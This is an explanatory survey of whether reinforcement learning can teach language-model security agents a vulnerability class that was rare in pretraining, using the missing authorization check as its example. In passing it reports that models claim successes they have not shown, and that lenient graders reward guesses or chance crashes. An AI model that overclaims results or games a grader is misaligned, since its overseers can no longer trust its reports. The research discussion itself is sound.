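# Can reinforcement learning teach a model a vulnerability class it barely saw in pretraining?

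## What the question means

A security agent is a language model that uses software tools to find, demonstrate or repair flaws in computer programs. Developers first train a general language model on text and code, then steer it toward security work, and finally let it attempt security tasks in a test environment, where a program checks each attempt and rewards success. This last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), and researchers disagree about what it can do. Some think it makes a model better at using what it already knows but cannot supply what earlier training left out. Others think it can build new skills, or that the result depends on the model it starts from. The disagreement matters in practice when a kind of flaw hardly appeared in the text the model learned from, because it is then unclear whether enough rewarded practice could teach the model to find that flaw.

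The answer depends on what counts as teaching, and on how anyone would know that the flaw hardly appeared.

### How developers make a security agent

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Developers run a very large, mixed body of text and code through the model, which learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its prediction errors. Anything the model has learned about security at this point comes from the advisories, textbooks, forum threads and software patches that happened to be in the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion in mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text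 they can handle.

Mid-training keeps pretraining's objective, next-token prediction, but changes the data. The term is recent, reportedly dating from a mid-2024 OpenAI job advertisement (*OctoThinker*, 2025), and has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and later fine-tuning that uses more specialised data than pretraining, usually with some general data mixed in.

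Next-token training on new documents is the obvious way to put new facts into a model. *MiST* (Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues, 2026) is a security example. It collected vulnerability records, catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques, detection rules and official guidance. A second language model rewrote this material as paraphrases, textbook chapters, short questions with answers, and explanations of severity scores. The finished models, which were also fine-tuned, gained 13.1 percentage points in mean accuracy on security benchmarks at the smaller size and 8.6 at the larger. These gains do not prove that the facts were new to the models because, as Ovadia and colleagues note, adapting a model often exposes knowledge it already had.

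Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a task with a good response or the full record of steps that led to one. The model learns to reproduce these token by token. This mostly changes how the model behaves, including how it follows instructions, calls tools and presents findings, but it can also teach facts that the demonstrations contain. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) gives an example of the gap this stage fills. Cisco's security model Foundation-Sec-8B was not designed for chat or following instructions, so Cisco trained a successor that was. Models can also produce demonstrations. In *CyberFactory* (2026), a teacher model worked through real vulnerabilities, and its successes became training material after executable checks confirmed them.

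RL with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose outcomes a program can check, without example answers to copy. The model makes rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task. The program rewards each rollout based on its outcome, and training makes the token sequences of well-rewarded rollouts more probable. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the group average. If every rollout fails and all failures earn the same reward, every reward equals the average and the task contributes nothing to the update. Much of the debate about what RL can teach stems from this fact. *Minerva* (2026) extends GRPO and applies it to questions about security threats whose answers a program can compare with a standard identifier.

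In discussions of RL, the base model is the model just before RL begins. It may already have been through mid-training and fine-tuning, so "the base model did not know this" is a different claim from "pretraining did not contain this."

For an agent, the checking program, or grader, is part of a harness, which also includes the tools, prompts and sandbox through which the agent works. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) describes a typical harness. A vulnerable program sits in a reproducible container. An interface gives the agent the problem, tools let it read and write inside the container, and the grader runs the agent's final submission. The designer has already reproduced at least one flaw, so the task has a solution. Brumley has a commercial interest in such environments, as an executive at Bugcrowd, a security company that supplies them to AI developers. But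 he has a simple reason for using a program as the grader, which is that models readily claim successes they have not demonstrated.

### Vulnerability classes and techniques

A vulnerability class is a group of security flaws that share a cause. The usual list is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue run by the non-profit MITRE. Version 5.0 contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). In the catalogue, a "weakness" is the underlying condition, and a "vulnerability" is an exploitable flaw that results from it in a particular product.

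CWE entries also differ in how abstract they are. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* orders them from pillars, the most abstract, through classes and bases to variants, which typically involve one language or technology. In everyday use, "vulnerability class" can mean an entry at any of these levels, not just what MITRE calls a class. A model that saw almost no examples of one variant in pretraining may have seen thousands of closely related ones, and learning that variant would then be a small step. It would have much more to learn if it had learned nothing about any weakness under an entire pillar.

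A technique is something a person or agent does, whereas a vulnerability class is a kind of fault in a program. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* for ATT&CK, its catalogue of adversary behaviour, describes a technique as how an adversary achieves a goal by performing an action. A model could recite the definition of a class without having a workable way to find an instance, or it could find flaws it cannot name by following a general testing routine. Evidence that training improved a model's technique is therefore weak evidence that the model learned a class.

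### One example: the missing authorization check

MITRE's *CWE-862* covers products that perform no authorization check when an actor tries to access a resource or perform an action. One of its examples is a bulletin board program with private messages. The program rejects incorrect usernames and passwords, but once users log in, it displays any message they request without checking whether it is addressed to them. Any member can therefore read another member's messages. Adding a single check that the message's "to" field matches the logged-in user's name fixes the flaw.

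This is not a class that models barely saw in pretraining. It ranks fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth the year before. It is a good example because its primitives are easy to name. Primitives are the single facts or skills that a solution needs and that can be tested separately.

One concept is the principal, the identity on whose behalf a request runs. Establishing who the principal is (authentication) differs from deciding what that principal may do (authorization). A model that hasn't learned this distinction would treat the bulletin board's password check as proof that the program controls access, and would classify the program as secure.

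Another concept is the object reference, a value in a request that identifies one stored item, here a message number. The user supplies this value and can change it. A model that lacked the concept would treat the number as ordinary input. It might confirm that the program accepts only digits but miss that another valid number identifies somebody else's message.

The model also has to know where a check belongs. The check must run on the server, on every route to the message, before the program returns the message, and it must apply the rule for that particular record. MITRE describes a medical database that restricts access to a single database account, although each record is meant only for one patient and that patient's doctor. A model without this primitive would stop looking once it found any check, or it would propose a fix in the user's browser, where the user can remove it.

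The agent also needs to know what the program's owners intended, which general reading cannot teach it. Some functions are open to everyone on purpose, so a missing check is not always a flaw, and MITRE notes that automated tools that look for missing checks may raise false alarms for this reason. The agent must learn the owners' intent from the documentation, the surrounding code or the task itself. The designer of the grader has the same difficulty, because the faulty bulletin board runs as its author wrote it, without crashing or reporting an error.

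### Three meanings of "adding knowledge"

Suppose a base model has all three primitives but combines them to find the flaw in only one attempt out of a hundred. In the rest, it comments on password storage or page layout. RL rewards the rare good attempt, and after training the model finds the flaw in sixty attempts out of a hundred. This is sharpening, where training makes the model more often produce a solution it already produced occasionally. The agent is far more useful than before, but it has learned no new primitives.

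In combination, by contrast, the model learns a new procedure by putting together parts it already had. For example, a model might handle the simple bulletin board well but fail on a program that splits the work in two. A web page accepts the message number, and later a background job, running under the service's own identity, fetches the message and sends it out. The model answers correctly when asked separately about principals, references and where checks belong, but in thousands of attempts it never carries the original principal from the page to the job. If training gets it to do so, it has learned by combination.

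Acquisition means learning a primitive, or basic concept, that the model lacked, such as the idea of an object reference. Before training, the model answers questions about object references incorrectly, however they are worded. After training, it would have to answer such questions correctly in a test separate from the training tasks. A higher score on the training tasks would not be enough, because the model could earn rewards without learning the concept. For example, if every program in the environment lacked a check, the model could earn full marks by reporting a missing check each time, without reading the code.

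Much of the dispute comes from switching between these meanings. For the same training run, "RL taught the agent something new" can be true if "something" means a combination of primitives and false if it means a primitive. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 81 papers on agents that carry out simulated attacks to test a system's security. It concludes that RL with verifiable rewards marks a shift in "capability acquisition", from imitation to self-improvement, and lets agents discover attack strategies that nobody had documented. This conclusion is compatible with all three meanings, so it cannot decide between them. Discovering an undocumented strategy could be acquisition in the strict sense, but the strategy could also be a new arrangement of familiar primitives. The base model may even have produced it occasionally before RL, since a strategy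 missing from the literature can still appear in a model's output.

### Counting attempts: pass@k

To separate sharpening from the other two, researchers need to know whether the base model could already solve the task if it had enough tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

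pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 0.366, so pass@100 is about 63%. If p is exactly zero, pass@k is zero for every k. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero to anything, so in practice a model's support consists of the complete solutions that it produces often enough for someone to find them within a feasible number of attempts. A solution that turns up once in a billion rollouts is possible in theory but outside the support, because no developer could feasibly run enough attempts to find it.

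The 63% applies to a single task with a 1% success rate. It doesn't necessarily hold for a benchmark with an average success rate of 1%. For example, if the model always solves one task out of a hundred and never solves the rest, its average pass@100 is also 1%. When the answer is a label from a short list, a hundred guesses will usually include the right one, so a high pass@100 is weak evidence of knowledge. A task that requires a working demonstration is much harder to pass by guessing.

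Many security papers report only pass@1. *CyberFactory*, for example, reports 58.1% on the CyberGym benchmark, 28.5 points above its starting model. This large practical gain came from training on demonstrations, but pass@1 doesn't show whether the starting model would have solved the additional tasks within a hundred attempts. RL results reported only as pass@1 have the same limitation, which affects how to interpret both the argument that RL only sharpens existing abilities and the training runs on security tasks.

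### Why "barely saw" is hard to check

Most developers do not publish their training corpora. Ettinger and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all the leading open work on RL with verifiable rewards had used models whose developers had not disclosed their pretraining or mid-training data. They warn that if mid-training data contained the test questions, rewards unrelated to correctness can raise scores as much as rewards for correct answers, and an experimenter would wrongly credit the RL. They released all of their own training data and removed overlaps between it and their RL tasks.

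Researchers can filter the data they add to a model, but this doesn't show what the model was trained on earlier. Ovadia and colleagues removed vulnerability records that benchmark questions were based on, and filtered out text that shared a run of thirteen words or word-pieces with the tests. But their models start from Qwen checkpoints, and Ettinger and colleagues list Qwen 3 among the models with undisclosed data.

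Publishing the pretraining corpus would not settle the matter either, because a class can appear in it under another name or without a name. For example, CWE 5.0 introduced an entry for hardware designs whose simulated behaviour differs from that of the synthesised implementation in ways that affect security. Engineers had discussed such mismatches long before then, but older corpora cannot contain the new entry number, so counting mentions of it would make the class look absent. A search can just as easily make a class look well covered when the corpus may repeat the official definition many times but contain almost no code with the flaw.

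Brumley's company turns newly discovered flaws into training tasks, which makes it less likely that a model has already memorised a particular flaw and its published solution. The survey by He and colleagues lists a benchmark study, CTFusion, that detected 71 cases of memorisation in security contests and a 29% drop in success after their removal. However, a new flaw can still belong to a very old class, so its novelty doesn't show how much of that class the model saw in pretraining. Brumley also describes cases where a model took a route unlike the public solution. These are evidence against simple replay, but they cannot establish that the model's training data was uncontaminated.

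Researchers who don't have the pretraining corpus can test the base model directly, one primitive at a time, with varied wording and many attempts. Such a test measures what the model can produce, not what it saw. A model may fail on material that was common in pretraining, or answer correctly by working from related material. For most of the models that developers train as security agents, "barely saw in pretraining" is therefore an inference from behaviour, and a study that relies on it needs to include the tests that support it.

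## The view that reinforcement learning only sharpens what is there

According to this view, RL makes a model produce its good solutions more often, but only solutions it could already have found by trying many times. This is because RL algorithms learn from the model's own attempts, so they have nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails. For example, if a model never notices when a program shows one user's messages to another, more failed attempts would bring it no closer to noticing.

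Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reasoning abilities of RL-trained models "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They limit this conclusion to current training methods, and their experiments cover mathematics, programming and visual reasoning but not security.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

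GRPO's comparison of each rollout with its group produces an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training makes that rollout more or less probable:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of about 3.87 and each failure gets about −0.26. For each rollout, the algorithm multiplies the gradient of its log-probability (the direction of weight change that would make it more probable) by its advantage, then adds up the results. The combined update pushes strongly toward making the success more probable and slightly toward making each failure less probable.

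Now suppose all 16 fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and the top of the fraction is 0 for every rollout. The standard deviation is also 0, so programmers add a small constant to the bottom to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then 0, and so is the sum. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and calls the result a zero-advantage group. The same happens when all 16 succeed, so GRPO learns only from tasks that the model solves in some rollouts and fails in others.

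This result concerns one task at one point in training. The other tasks in the batch still change the weights, which the model also uses for the failed task. Training on easier programs may therefore raise the chance of success on a harder one until some group contains a success. The sharpening view must also assume that this spillover is too weak to reach solutions far outside the base model's support, which the derivation does not show.

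Changing the baseline has a limited effect. PPO replaces the group mean with a second network's prediction of the reward. If that network predicts 0.05 and every rollout fails, each rollout has an advantage of roughly −0.05, so the gradient is no longer zero. But the update only makes the failed attempts less probable, without singling out what the model should have tried. Language models turn scores into probabilities with softmax, and a step that lowers one option's score raises the others' in proportion to their current probabilities. The score of an alternative with probability 0.3 rises 300 million times as much as that of one with probability 10^-9. Averaged over many attempts, the baseline's contributions cancel out, because a baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected direction. Once the second network has learned to predict failure, its prediction falls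 to zero and the advantages vanish again.

Negative rewards have the same problem. If every attempt in a group fails and receives −1, the group mean is also −1 and every advantage is 0. There is a gradient only when failures receive different rewards. For instance, if a malformed report is penalized more than a well-formed wrong one, the model learns to write well-formed wrong reports. Partial credit or written feedback could help more, as long as the environment contains the knowledge the model lacks.

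### How rare is too rare

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that softmax gives some probability to every finite output that the generation rules allow, so solutions outside the support still have some probability. Whether RL can reach such a solution depends on how many attempts the developer can afford.

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16, which is the pass@k formula with k = 16. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 such groups, or 1.6 million rollouts, on tasks that all need the same kind of solution.

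| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group contains a success | Expected groups with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14.9% | about 14,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | about 1,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.016% | about 16 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000016% | about 0.002 |

If the model succeeds once in a billion attempts, the whole run has about one chance in 600 of containing a success. Seeing one would take a billion attempts on average, or 1,900 years of machine time at a minute per attempt. "Absent" in this debate therefore means out of reach for a given budget, and a developer with a thousand times the computing power would find fewer solutions absent.

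The calculation holds p fixed. In a real run, p can rise after the first success or through practice on other tasks, so sixteen useful groups might be enough to start a sustained rise. But if those groups come far apart, updates from other tasks might undo their effect.

A low p also does not indicate why a solution is rare. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, the success rate is one in 100,000, even though the model has every primitive. A single missing primitive could produce the same rate. Since GRPO has the same difficulty in both cases, the strongest form of the sharpening view denies that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine primitives it already has, as well as to acquire new ones.

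A long series of failures also doesn't prove that training would fail. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about one in 2,700. At that rate, the run described above would contain more than 500 useful groups.

### What happens when base models get more attempts

If RL gave a model solutions that its base model lacked, the RL-trained model should keep its lead however many attempts both get. Yue and colleagues tested this with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they used models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and gave each base model and its RL-trained version the same prompts and sampling settings. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and in most comparisons overtook them.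 On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. Pass@1 on the test problems rose from 10.2% before training to 25.1% after 150 steps and 28.3% after 450. Pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3% and then to 63.9%. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. The later training mostly improved performance on problems the model had practised, and the model solved fewer of the test problems within 256 attempts.

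Their detailed results are more mixed than their summary, in which base models are consistently ahead at large k. Of the six RL algorithms they compared on the same model, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the test problems. All six did on the MATH500 benchmark, although the base model already scored 96.2% there, which left little room for gains. The comparison supports the weaker claim that every algorithm more than doubled pass@1 on the test problems and none changed pass@256 by much more than two points.

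The overlap between solved problems also supports this view. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, within the allowed attempts. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

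Yue and colleagues then asked whether the base model would plausibly write the RL-trained model's solutions. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives each successive token a high probability. The RL-trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, comparable to the answers the base model was most likely to write itself. This evidence is thin because it comes from only two problems and because perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. If a thousand-token answer depends on one token to which the base model gives a probability of one in a billion, that token raises the perplexity by only about 2%. An answer could therefore have low perplexity and still contain a step that the base model would practically never produce.

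Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses question by question, which shows changes that an average can hide. One model they tested, ProRL-1.5B-v2, came out of a long RL run designed to keep the model exploring. Given at least 1,024 attempts per question, this model and its base model solved 2,388 questions in common. The RL-trained model alone solved another 48, and the base model alone solved another 175. Losses exceeded gains in all eight pairs of models that Wu and colleagues tested.

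Chance explains some of these changes. A question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts can count as solved in one batch of attempts and unsolved in the next, even if the model stays the same. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. It could account for the 16 gains and 23 losses of one 14-billion-parameter model, but hardly for 48 gains and 175 losses.

Sharpening can greatly improve first-attempt accuracy on individual tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, RL raised first-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and the RL-trained model only 30%.

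The base models could still learn more. Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same mathematics dataset, once with RL and once with supervised fine-tuning. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, the RL-trained model scored 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%, the original model 63.2% and the RL-trained model 55.2%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, outperformed its own base model at every number of attempts tested. Unlike an outcome reward, demonstrations can contain solutions that the learner would not have produced.

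Cai and colleagues' results fit this explanation, although their title suggests the opposite. Across five models, ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. For their own method, they identified problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran RL. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. They describe the teacher's solutions as introducing new reasoning patterns and RL as consolidating them, which is what the sharpening view predicts.

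### Tracing outputs to known pretraining data

These experiments compare models before and after RL, but they cannot show where the solutions came from, because the developers of most of the models kept the pretraining data private. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data. Their mixtures included up to three collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. Solutions were short programs in TinyGSM, code in a different style in OpenMathInstruct1, and ordinary prose in OpenMathInstruct2. The researchers then ran RL on school-level word problems and tracked which format each answer followed.

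The models settled quickly on one format. In one run, 62% of a small model's answers initially used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used TinyGSM's. Within one pass over the RL questions, the model had mostly switched to TinyGSM's. The largest accuracy gains generally coincided with such switches. In a run with all three collections, pass@64 declined toward the end of training, which is consistent with RL discarding alternatives.

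RL usually, but not always, selected the format in which the model was most accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started RL with a split between formats similar to that in the earlier run, but it settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start. It ended up less accurate than the earlier model. The pretraining mixture had affected what RL amplified in a way that was not visible in the initial outputs.

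Some of the narrowing may be avoidable. With a stronger penalty for departing from the base model, the model still gave some prose answers and pass@64 held steady, while pass@1 was about the same. But Yue and colleagues found that adding such a penalty to GRPO sharply lowered pass@128, so whether it helps may depend on the setting.

Zhao and colleagues varied the style and quantity of worked solutions, but they did not remove a mathematical concept from pretraining and then test whether RL could restore it. Their experiment showed that RL selects among formats that a model has seen, but it left open whether RL can supply missing knowledge. They also found that practice on the easier word problems improved results on harder benchmarks. People who hold the sharpening view have to treat this kind of transfer as limited.

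### What the theory of coverage establishes

Wu and colleagues provide a mathematical description of sharpening. They take a single question with a finite set of possible outputs and hold the base model's distribution over those outputs fixed. They then look for the distribution that earns a required average reward while departing from the base model as little as possible. (They measure departure by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) In the solution, every correct output becomes more probable by the same factor. If the base model answers correctly with probability c, and training gives correct outputs a relative weight w, the new success probability is

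wc / (1 − c + wc).

Setting w = 1,000 raises a success rate of one in a thousand to about one half, and a success rate of one in a billion to about one in a million. The proportions among correct outputs stay the same, so if 99% of the model's correct solutions used one method before training, 99% still do afterwards.

This idealised result also conflicts with part of the sharpening view, because it implies that pass@k can never fall, yet pass@k often falls in practice. The losses must come from what the idealisation leaves out, such as finite samples and weights that all questions share, so a better algorithm might avoid them. The formula also implies that a large enough w would make even a one-in-a-billion solution nearly certain. It leaves out the sampling needed to find such a solution, because it assumes that the learner can reweight outputs it has never sampled.

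Theorists describe that cost with the concept of coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, compare a model with a better source of responses, such as an expert. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response drawn from the expert is at least N times less probable under the model:

Cov_N = P[ expert probability / model probability ≥ N ].

A low Cov_N is good. In the earlier example, a web page hands a message number to a background job. Suppose 40% of an expert's reviews of that program follow the user's identity into the job, and each of these is over 1,000 times rarer under the model, while the model writes the expert's other reviews about as often as the expert does. Cov_1000 is then 0.4. Chen and colleagues prove that if one draws about N responses and keeps the best, the reward lost relative to the expert is of the same order as Cov_N. Keeping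 the best of about 1,000 reviews would therefore still leave a shortfall on the order of 0.4.

The proof assumes that some model in the class under study matches the pretraining distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues also assume that the pretraining data contains good responses to the task with at least some minimum probability, and they see little hope for next-token prediction otherwise. The second assumption is in doubt for a vulnerability class that barely appeared in pretraining. The theorem is about repeated sampling from a fixed model. Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary" for GRPO, and they cite Yue and colleagues for this claim. Their theory therefore cannot independently confirm the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

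Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a result about learning itself. They consider any algorithm that works by drawing samples from the model, and count the samples it needs to reach a near-optimal policy. Up to constant factors, the number is at least

min( C, exp(R/β) ).

Here C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal policy and under the base model, R is the maximum reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. If the penalty is weak and the optimal policy makes some response a million times more probable than the base model does, the algorithm needs on the order of a million samples. If the penalty is strong, the optimal policy stays close to the base model, so the algorithm has little new behavior to find.

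The lower bound applies to the computation needed to generate responses. An algorithm that deliberately seeks out informative responses may need few graded attempts even when coverage is poor, but it still has to generate those responses. On security tasks, the search would therefore still require this computation even if grading required very little.

Foster and colleagues assume that training adjusts the base model only through a weighted sum of fixed features, roughly like training only a network's last layer. They also assume that these features can express the optimal policy, which could be false if a primitive is missing. For example, if no feature responds to whether a message belongs to the logged-in user, no weighting will produce the right behaviour. Real RL can also change the features, which the theory does not cover.

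They also prove that, under further assumptions, a learner that explores one step at a time needs good coverage only of individual tokens, not of whole responses. If a solution has ten steps and the base model makes each one ten times too rare, the whole solution is ten billion times too rare, but no single step is very hard to find. Security agents work in steps, so results about single, complete answers may overstate the obstacle for them.

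### How much information a reward carries

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, and it carries much less when the outcome is predictable. If the success rate is p, the average information per attempt is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this is one bit. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.011 bits, so a thousand attempts yield about 11 bits. At p = one in a billion, all 1.6 million rollouts in the earlier example would together yield about 0.05 bits.

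A demonstration gives the model far more new information than a reward does. Wu and colleagues measured a base model's perplexity on solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. For 2024 AIME problems that neither the base model nor its RL-trained version could solve, the perplexity was 8.76, or about 3.1 bits per token. A thousand-token solution would therefore contain over 3,000 bits. Much of this reflects wording and style rather than mathematics, but even a small fraction of it is more than the model would get from a thousand rewards on a task it rarely solves.

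The comparison helps explain why RL is good at sharpening, since choosing among a thousand methods that a model already has takes only about ten bits. But it does not prove that RL can only sharpen. A million rewards on tasks that the model solves half the time could carry up to a million bits, and a short rule such as "check that the message belongs to this user" needs far fewer. The information argument sets an upper bound on how fast a model can learn from rewards. To rule out learning something new, its proponents also have to show that useful rewards almost never arrive.

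If RL mostly selects among existing abilities, it might also change little inside the network. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for such changes in attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. As they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, they repeatedly identified the heads that mattered for competition problems. Supervised fine-tuning added many heads to this set, and most of them remained active. GRPO activated a few at a time and dropped many of them as the reward fluctuated. They conclude that GRPO mainly reuses existing knowledge and pathways.

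That interpretation goes beyond the measurement, because a small change in the network could connect two existing abilities and let the model solve a new kind of problem. The method of identifying important heads is also imperfect. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another model's solutions, switching off the supposed reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

### Whether large-k scores measure ability

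The strongest evidence for the sharpening view depends on pass@k at large k, and critics object that such scores can reward guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. A base model whose answers vary widely could therefore match an RL-trained model's score without reasoning correctly.

Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k (CoT stands for chain of thought), which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning are correct. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report that such measures often show larger gains from RL than scoring answers alone does, especially where training rewards the reasoning process. If so, part of the base models' strength at large k comes from lucky answers.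 But they also warn that written reasoning need not reflect how a model reached its answer, so a valid chain does not prove understanding.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes to check whether they were lucky guesses. Of 25 school-level problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. For the RL-trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. Among the hardest AIME problems that each model solved, counting only those where the reasoning could be clearly judged, the base model had a correct chain for five of six and the RL-trained model for four of six. When Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could guess without reasoning, 18 of the 30 remained and the curves looked similar. These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains everything, but they cover only a few dozen problems.

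Measurement errors can also favour RL. Tu and colleagues point out that many reports allow the RL-trained model more attempts than the base model, or use test questions that may have been in the training data. When they reran two published models under standard conditions, the AIME 2024 scores differed from the reported ones by about 8 and 6 points. Several members of this group also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, so the two papers are not fully independent.

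The guessing objection is weaker for tasks with strict graders. Yue and colleagues argue that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and their programming results followed the same pattern as their mathematics results. The nearest equivalent in security is a grader that requires a working demonstration. For example, the grader could hide a random 128-bit value in data that the agent should not be able to read, and pass the agent only if it reports that value. No feasible number of guesses would succeed. The objection remains strong for security tasks where the agent only has to give a label, such as whether a function is vulnerable.

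Even a strict grader can make mistakes, and a large k magnifies their effect, as Wu and colleagues note. If a grader wrongly accepts one attempt in 10,000, a model that cannot solve the task will appear to solve it within 8,192 attempts about 56% of the time. In security tasks, an agent can also run tools that automatically try many inputs, so a grader that accepts any crash may reward the agent for a flaw its tools found by chance. In that case, success within k attempts shows that the agent and its tools can reach a solution, but not that the model understands the vulnerability class.

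## The view that reinforcement learning can build new skills

Supporters of this view accept that a model learns nothing from a task while every attempt at it fails. They argue that practice on easier tasks, partial credit or a few demonstrations can lead to a first success, and that RL can then turn scattered successes into a procedure the model could not carry out before. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that a model can still learn a task it never fully solved before training, because it may already have all the parts of a solution.

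In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. They therefore claim that RL can teach a model to combine abilities it already has, but not that RL can teach the individual abilities. This still conflicts with Yue and colleagues' conclusion that the base model bounds what RL can achieve, because a combination the base model practically never produces lies outside that bound.

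### Teaching a model to combine functions

Yuan and colleagues built a task in which they controlled every primitive. They wrote 25 small functions that transform a string of letters, for example by removing its vowels or collapsing repeated letters, and gave each a meaningless name such as func_16. The model had to predict the output without running any code. No pretraining corpus could reveal what func_16 does, so the researchers knew that the model lacked this knowledge at the start and did not have to infer this from its behaviour.

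The researchers taught their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the functions one at a time. They showed it a function's definition, collected its correct worked answers, deleted the definition from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of the resulting examples. From then on, the model saw only the functions' names. It had therefore learned all the functions through supervised training before RL began.

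During RL, the prompts contained nested functions such as func_2(func_16(x)). The reward was 1 for the correct final string and 0 for anything else, and the model had no worked answers to copy. The researchers used one set of functions for this stage and kept the others for testing, so the test problems combined functions that the model had never practised combining.

| Training after the model had learned the functions | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three nested functions |
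|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on four nested functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised chains longer than two. The weak result for fine-tuning is consistent with the experiments in which it did better than RL, because the demonstrations in those experiments could contain solutions from outside the model, while here the model was copying its own successes.

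On hard problems with five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as it had for Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed new skills because they averaged over problems that the base models could mostly solve already, which left little need for RL to build new skills. This can only be part of the explanation, because the base model that Yue and colleagues followed through training left about 31% of its test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, so it had plenty of room to improve.

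RL also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the model's answers to three-function problems. Before RL, more than half of the failures ignored the nesting altogether, and over 35% misread it. After RL on pairs of functions, no answer ignored the nesting, and most of the remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

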